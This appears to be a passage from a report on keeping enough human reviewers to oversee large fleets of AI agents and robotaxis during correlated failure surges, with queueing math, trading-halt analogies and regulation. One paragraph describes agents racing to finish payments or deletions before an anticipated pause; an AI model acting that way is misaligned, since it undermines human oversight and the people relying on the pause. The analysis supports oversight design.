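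When a fleet is split between two models, both may still make the same mistakes, as tests have shown, and agents in both halves may read the same hostile web page. The split protects better against an outage at one provider, if the models come from different companies. Even then, agents that all switch to the working model at once can exceed its provider's rate limit.

### Automatic pauses

An automatic pause stops agents when their escalation rate passes a limit, without waiting for a person to notice, so it is most valuable against faults that spread in seconds. It can use the same count that detects a surge, but the limit should be higher because a false pause does more harm than a false alert. If escalations arrived independently, a limit of 30 in six minutes would almost never cause a false pause. In a fleet whose rate naturally rises and falls, that limit could stop healthy agents every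 week.

Alibaba's network has a small-scale version of this. When a device loses data, software isolates it automatically, but only if the other devices in its group have no alerts and traffic is low enough for them to take over. In one case, this solved the problem in about a minute without human action. The software also prepares a way to reverse the isolation in case it was a mistake.

A pause triggered by escalations cannot respond to a silent failure. It also gives an attacker an easy way to stop the fleet, since making 30 agents ask for help may take less effort than making one do something harmful. And if every pause loses a department a morning's work, its managers will want agents that escalate less, which would weaken the signal that the pause depends on.

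### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have used automatic pauses for decades. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally stops all trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The halts give investors time to find out why prices are falling and decide what to do.

The main objection is that traders who expect a halt may sell early because they fear being unable to sell later, which pushes prices toward the limit and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument in a theoretical model in 1994.

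China's experience in January 2016 seemed to confirm it. A 5% fall in the main Chinese index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, it reached the 7% limit in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the system that day, after it had closed the market twice in its first four days of use. Because the two limits were so close together, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to rush to sell.

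The American halts of March 2020 went better. Trading stopped on four days after prices fell 7%, and the decline never reached the next limit of 13%. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. Four halts in one month are limited evidence, and bad news about the pandemic was moving prices at the same time. Still, the contrast with China suggests that the distance between limits matters.

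Agents may rush to complete payments or deletions before a pause if they can see it coming and their instructions reward finished work. Staff might also push urgent jobs through, or turn off checks that would delay them. No one appears to have measured this in a working fleet. A company could reduce the risk by hiding the escalation count from agents and by pausing hard-to-undo actions at a lower count than other actions.

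### When the pause does the damage

Pausing a fleet can do much more harm than a trading halt, which leaves shares where they are and strands nobody on the road. If a fault affects 500 of the 10,000 agents, pausing the whole fleet also stops the 9,500 that were working. The pause is then itself a common cause, and it affects every agent rather than only the 500 with the fault.

If a built-in rule stopped the cars in Wuhan, as one commentary claims, a safety measure left them standing in traffic. Stopping a fleet of delivery vehicles, hospital schedulers or payment agents would also disrupt everyone who depends on it, many of whom might then call the company at once.

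Restarting can cause a second surge. If each of the 10,000 paused agents needed a six-minute review before it resumed, the 16 reviewers would need more than 62 hours. If all the agents resumed automatically at once, they would send their delayed work to the same services simultaneously, as happened during AWS's congestive collapse. The company therefore needs to restart the fleet in stages, as it would release an update.

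A narrower pause avoids much of this. It can cover only the agents that share the suspected cause, and block new tasks and hard-to-undo actions while letting safe work finish. For example, a robotaxi company would stop accepting riders and let its cars leave the traffic lanes before halting. Alibaba's rule for isolating devices is also useful here. The software isolates a device without human approval only if the rest of the group is healthy, and leaves the decision to a person when many devices have alerts at once.

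## Reserve staff, stress tests and legal duties

Grouping escalations and pausing agents can shrink a surge, but neither helps much when each agent needs its own answer or when nobody can find the common cause. The company then needs more reviewers than it has on duty. A permanent team of 210 could finish 500 simultaneous escalations within 15 minutes, but on a normal day they would be busy less than 5% of the time. Reviewers added at short notice, known as surge capacity, cost less but help only if they start work soon enough.

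### The newsvendor rule

The basic calculation takes its name from a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many copies to buy. An unsold copy wastes its price, and a missing copy loses a sale. For reviewers, let *c* be the cost of having one more person on duty for an hour and *p* the cost of being one person short for an hour. An extra reviewer costs *c* for certain, but saves *p* only if the number needed, *D*, exceeds the number already on duty, *s*. The company should therefore keep adding reviewers until

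$$P(D > s) = \frac{c}{p}.$$

The fleet of 10,000 agents keeps an average of 10 reviewers busy. If escalations are independent, the chance of needing more than 15 reviewers is 4.9%, and the chance of needing more than 16 is 2.7%. If a shortage costs 30 times as much as a reviewer, an extra reviewer is worth having when the chance of needing one is above 1/30, or 3.3%. That justifies a sixteenth reviewer but not a seventeenth. At $50 an hour for a reviewer, a shortage costs $1,500 an hour, or $150 for each of the ten escalations the missing reviewer would have answered in that hour.

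By the same rule, a permanent reserve is very hard to justify. Suppose the shock of 500 comes once a month and 210 reviewers clear it in 15 minutes. The company needs the last of those reviewers for three hours a year, or 0.034% of the time. To justify employing that person all year, an hour of being one reviewer short would have to cost about 2,900 times a reviewer's hourly pay. However, the rule understates the value of a reserve because it leaves out the ordinary escalations delayed by the surge.

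### Calling in extra staff

Hu, Chan and Dong (2025), in *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, add a second decision. A hospital manager sets the regular staff weeks ahead, then calls in extra nurses at higher pay once a forecast shows how busy the shift will be. One more regular nurse costs *c*₁ and saves the surge rate, *c*₂, on every shift when the manager would otherwise have called someone in. The manager should therefore add regular nurses until

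$$P(D > s) = \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

After the forecast, surge nurses bring the total up to the expected load plus a square-root margin for chance variation.

Hu and colleagues assume that regular nurses earn $45 an hour and surge nurses $67.50. Regular pay is then two thirds of surge pay, so the manager would need surge nurses on two shifts out of three. This is the cheapest plan if extra nurses always come when called, though it may look like chronic understaffing.

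Surge staff save the most when demand varies mainly because the overall rate changes, since a forecast can predict a busy shift but not the random timing of individual arrivals. At a New York emergency department that treats over 90,000 patients a year, the standard deviation of arrivals grew roughly as the average to the power 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.99). The power would be 0.5 for Poisson arrivals, and it was about 0.6 for the city's 311 calls.

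In a simulated year at that hospital, the two-stage rule met the same targets for waiting and walkouts as the ordinary newsvendor rule while spending 10–16% less on nurses, a saving of $1.6 million to $3.1 million. The late forecast was only about 12% more accurate than the early one. Part of the saving probably came from the rule also using the number of patients already in the department when the shift began. The simulation also let the manager call in nurses right before a shift, which few hospitals could do.

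Forecast errors can cancel the benefit of surge staff. In another simulation, Hu and colleagues varied how much of the uncertainty the late forecast missed. When it missed a quarter or more, a manager who ignored possible errors did worse than one who never called in surge staff. A rule that allowed for errors still did better than having no surge staff. Planning surge staff is harder for a fleet whose surges come from faulty updates, because nothing predicts those surges.

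### A trial in a working hospital

*Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the method that ran for over four months in a department that saw about 250 patients a day. Managers chose the number of surge nurses one day ahead. Adjusted for how busy the department was, staffing costs fell by $162 an hour compared with the period before the trial. The average wait rose from 29 to 33 minutes.

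The department often could not find enough nurses. On day shifts, managers reported this problem 41% of the time and followed the method's recommendation only 17% of the time. On average, 3.5 fewer nurses were on duty than the method recommended, so some of the saving may reflect nurses the hospital tried to hire but could not. The department also had fewer highly experienced nurses during the trial, which may have reduced the wage bill.

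The hospital paid the same bonus however little notice it gave staff. Hu and colleagues suggest paying more for shorter notice. A company that runs agents would need to do the same, because it would ask people to start within minutes rather than the next day.

### What a reserve costs

The company needs 194 more reviewers to go from 16 to 210. The table assumes that each costs $50 an hour, that the reserve must be available around the clock, and that the shock of 500 comes once a month.

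| Type of reserve | Assumption | Cost per year | Cost per surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 194 extra people always on duty | $85 million | $7.1 million |
| On-call staff | 10% of normal pay for being available | $8.5 million | $710,000 |
| Cross-trained employees | 815 people, each with 20 hours of training a year | $0.8 million | $68,000 |
| Permanent staff shared by ten companies | Each pays a tenth | $8.5 million | $710,000 |

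Without a reserve, about 1,250 escalations in each surge miss a ten-minute limit. If each late answer costs $150, the harm is about $190,000 per surge, so only the cross-trained employees are worth the money. On-call staff would be worthwhile only if a late answer cost at least $600. If surges came once a year instead of once a month, even the cross-trained reserve would cost more than four times as much as the harm it could prevent.

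Cross-trained employees are cheap because the company already pays them for other work. But the company would need 815 suitable employees, spread evenly over nights and weekends, and it may not have them if it has handed its work to 10,000 agents. Their skills would also fade. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a share of decisions for people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills. A company could give some of those decisions to its cross-trained staff.

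On-call staff have fewer competing duties. Hu and colleagues describe a version of their rule in which the hospital pays nurses a small amount to be available and the surge rate if it calls them in. A company that uses this arrangement must choose the size of the pool in advance, and a surge larger than it planned for will exhaust the pool.

Waymo told California's regulator in January 2026 that it had incident managers on duty at all hours and more than 100 specialists it could call on at any time. The filing describes specialised support during the most serious incidents. It is unclear whether any of these people can answer a car's request or how soon they would start.

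### Reserves shared between companies

Sharing a reserve works well if the companies' surges are unrelated. Suppose ten companies like the one in the example share the 194 people, and each has a 15-minute surge once a month. The chance that any given surge overlaps with another company's is less than 1%, so each company nearly always gets the whole reserve for a tenth of the price.

If all ten companies use the same model provider and it fails, they produce 5,000 escalations at once, and each company gets about 19 extra reviewers instead of 194. The last escalation waits about 1 hour 24 minutes instead of 14 minutes, which is less than half the wait without a reserve but much longer than the wait the members paid for. If the reserve's own screens depend on the failed service, the extra reviewers may not be able to work at all.

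Companies that share a reserve could avoid all needing it at once by choosing partners with different models, cloud regions and cities. But reviewers can most easily stand in for one another when their companies do similar work, and such companies are also likely to use the same suppliers. A robotaxi company would get little help from people trained to check invoices and more from a competitor's remote assistants, but those assistants might be busy with the same power cut.

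### How soon the reserve starts work

A large reserve helps little if it arrives late. The table shows the effect of different delays in bringing in the 194 extra reviewers during the shock of 500. Until they start, the regular 16 work alone.

| Reserve starts after | Of the 500, still waiting at that point | Backlog clears after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 494 | 15 min |
| 15 minutes | 454 | 29 min |
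| 1 hour | 334 | 1 h 13 min |
| 2 hours | 174 | 2 h 11 min |
| 4 hours | 0 | 4 h 8 min |
| No reserve | – | 8 h 14 min |

The regular team reaches the last of the 500 surge requests after about 3 hours 5 minutes. A reserve that takes longer than that to start handles only the ordinary requests that queued behind them. A reserve that starts sooner can also be smaller. Sixteen extra reviewers who start immediately clear the backlog in 2 hours 10 minutes, about as soon as 194 who start after two hours.

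With a ten-minute limit, a reserve that starts after 15 minutes is too late for the 467 escalations from the shock that the regular team misses. It still cuts total late answers from about 1,250 to about 500, because ordinary escalations stop piling up. If the agents could wait safely for an hour, the same reserve would answer all 467 in time. Call-in time therefore matters most where the reversibility window is short, and a company with a very short window needs people already on duty or a safe default action.

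### Tests that reveal a shortage

The whole reserve depends on enough on-call staff starting work soon after they are paged. Paging them without warning, by day and at night, shows how many do so and how quickly, and it costs little.

A company can test how reviewers handle a surge by replaying a past outage. It sends them the recorded escalations at their original speed, with the agents disconnected so that no answer takes effect. If all 16 reviewers took part in a replay of 500 escalations, real ones would wait for hours. A smaller test gives nearly the same result because the wait depends mainly on the number of escalations per reviewer. Four reviewers who receive 125 replayed escalations at once, plus 25 simulated ordinary ones an hour, should take about 3 hours 5 minutes to start on the last of the 125, just as 16 would with 500. The other 12 can keep up with real work in the meantime.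 A small test can still miss problems that appear only at full size, such as software that slows down when the queue is long.

To choose the size of the replay, a company needs to know how many agents one fault would affect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends breaking parts of a test system on purpose, for example by making services unavailable, delaying responses or corrupting intermediate results. The company can then count the agents that escalate and those that fail without escalating.

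The framework also recommends planting known errors among the requests to check reviewers' accuracy as well as their speed. When a test case comes from the company's own records, staff first work out the right answer without a time limit, then compare it with what reviewers decide under normal pressure. If one request in 100 is a planted error, the 16 reviewers will see about 100 planted errors in four days, enough to measure an 80% detection rate to within about 8 percentage points. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. However, reviewers who learn to recognise the planted errors will score well without getting better at catching real ones.

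A company would use such results to enforce the framework's maximum load per reviewer, with a separate maximum for each level of risk. It would also track how long requests have been waiting, how long each review takes and how often reviewers overrule an agent. The framework is voluntary guidance and gives no numbers. If the limit were eight reviews an hour, the 16 reviewers would be under it on a normal day, when they handle about six an hour each, but the shock would push them over it immediately. The limit would protect them only if the company had already decided which agents to pause.

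### Drills with emergency services

Robotaxi companies also need to test their hotlines with the people who call them. During the San Francisco power cut, dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline would have kept a single telephone line busy only about half the time. Three dedicated staff could have answered about 98% of these calls immediately, according to the Erlang C queueing formula, even if every call took the full average of five minutes. The number of calls was therefore not the main problem.

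A drill that tested only the hotline would probably have found nothing wrong. A drill has to test the hotline while the cars are also sending a surge of requests, because the same staff may handle both. It should continue until someone has moved the car, because the car can still block the road after staff answer the call. It could also require a crew to reach the car through traffic with some streets closed.

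### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the most significant update since 2018. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

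These rules address two of the failures in San Francisco: the long holds on the hotline and the car in an area that the city had asked companies to avoid. But the 30-second limit applies to responding to a call, not to removing a car. The two-minute limit applies to the order to leave, so a car waiting for a remote assistant could still be in the area much later. Cars must leave a closed area, and the DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if they do not.

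*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (Covington, 2026) explains that companies must also tell first responders how to remove a car from the road and must support their training. This should help firefighters move a stranded car faster, though San Francisco objects to their having to do it at all.

The rules set licence, permit and training standards for remote staff. The DMV's summary mentions no minimum number of staff. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, an earlier draft would have required companies to calculate and report a maximum number of vehicles, apparently for each remote worker. Such a rule would let each company propose its own ratio, and the DMV could then ask for the calculation behind it.

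California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency also dropped reports of disengagements because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies instead report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, among other things. These figures would help show how often cars stop together, but the summary lists no report of how often cars ask for help, the main number needed to calculate staffing.

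The rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds when public safety requires it. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The order does not appear to concern staffing, but it shows that the DMV is willing to restrict the state's best-known robotaxi fleet.

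### San Francisco's proposal and Waymo's reply

In January 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission asked what it should learn from the power cut. SFMTA asked the commission to work with the DMV to require each company to write an emergency plan suited to its fleet size and consult public agencies about it. Companies would test the plan in tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented emergency, and on the road if an agency asked. They would update the plan as their fleet or service area grew, and tell local authorities the number, duration and location of long stops.

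It makes sense for plans to scale with fleet size, because a common cause that stops a fixed share of cars stops more cars in a larger fleet, while the number of streets and fire crews stays the same. The proposal does not specify how many reviewers or tow trucks a given fleet would need. Exercises would help answer that, but only if they measured waiting times instead of just checking that a plan existed.

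Waymo had told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the proceeding to address. It argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and that it had already made improvements. Waymo made its main changes within six weeks, while the DMV adopted its new rules a year after first requesting comments on them. A detailed rule about dark signals also would not have helped the cars stranded by fireworks traffic in July.

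But a duty to plan and test need not name a particular cause of failure. It would also let outsiders check whether Waymo's changes worked. The city had reported in June 2025, six months before the power cut, that the hotline response was ineffective, so relying on the company to correct itself had already failed once.

In August 2026 the commission let Waymo expand its service in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). It is unclear whether the approval included any of the duties San Francisco wanted. This matters because, in the city's experience, companies cooperate most while waiting for a permit.

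### The Senate inquiry and the EU AI Act

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded after its 2026 inquiry that no federal standards govern remote assistance in the United States. The seven companies in the inquiry differed widely in how they train, locate and connect their remote staff. Waymo was the only one to use assistants abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants had no US driving licence. Average one-way signal delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

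Those delays exclude the time a car waits for a person to respond. In a surge, a car may wait minutes for an assistant, so eliminating the network delay would hardly help. The inquiry, which has no legal force, calls for clear safety benchmarks before companies expand further, but its findings do not cover how many simultaneous requests a company could handle.

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, reject its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if reviewers have no time to answer, but the Act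 sets no maximum workload.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It does not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules. Many business agents, such as those that order supplies, would probably not count as high-risk.

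| Rule or proposal | Staffing ratio | Response time | Surge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV's rules | None in its summary | 30 seconds for first responders; 2 minutes to order cars out of a closed area | None in its summary |
| US federal law on remote assistance | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None, but two people must confirm certain biometric identifications | None | None |
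| San Francisco's proposal | None | None | Tabletop and, on request, road exercises |

### Fixed ratios or performance standards

A regulator could instead require a fixed ratio of reviewers to agents, as China long did with about one remote operator for every three robotaxis. An inspector can check a ratio by counting people, and a company can't avoid it by promising that its software rarely needs help. But the ratio doesn't depend on how often agents escalate or how long each answer takes, so it gives companies no reason to improve either. *Prediction-Driven Staffing for Emergency Departments* criticises the hospital equivalent, a fixed number of patients per nurse, because it doesn't account for the effect of staffing on crowding. Having too few reviewers can similarly create more work if agents repeat unanswered requests.

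A fixed ratio of reviewers to agents is easier to justify for correlated failures than for ordinary demand. If escalations are independent, a large fleet needs fewer reviewers per agent, so a fixed ratio wastes money. But if a fault makes 5% of agents escalate at once, reviewing every case within 15 minutes takes 210 reviewers for 10,000 agents and 2,100 for 100,000, or one for every 48 agents at either size. The right ratio depends on the share of agents that escalate; at 10%, the company would need one reviewer for every 24.

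A performance standard sets the result and lets the company decide how to achieve it, but the wrong measure can hide a surge. For example, the team of 16 would meet a rule that reviewers must start 95% of each month's escalations within a minute, even in a month with a shock of 500. Companies could also meet a time limit by answering carelessly or by making agents ask less often, so a regulator would need to check the quality of answers and sample the actions that agents took without asking.

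A standard aimed at correlated failures could require a company to show, in an unannounced drill, that it can begin reviewing escalations from 5% of its fleet within ten minutes. The company in the example would need about 191 reviewers if they handled each request separately. It could use far fewer if it proved that a single decision would settle most of the requests, or that its agents could safely wait longer. The regulator would have to choose the percentage, and no company has published the failure records needed to judge whether 5% is too high or too low.
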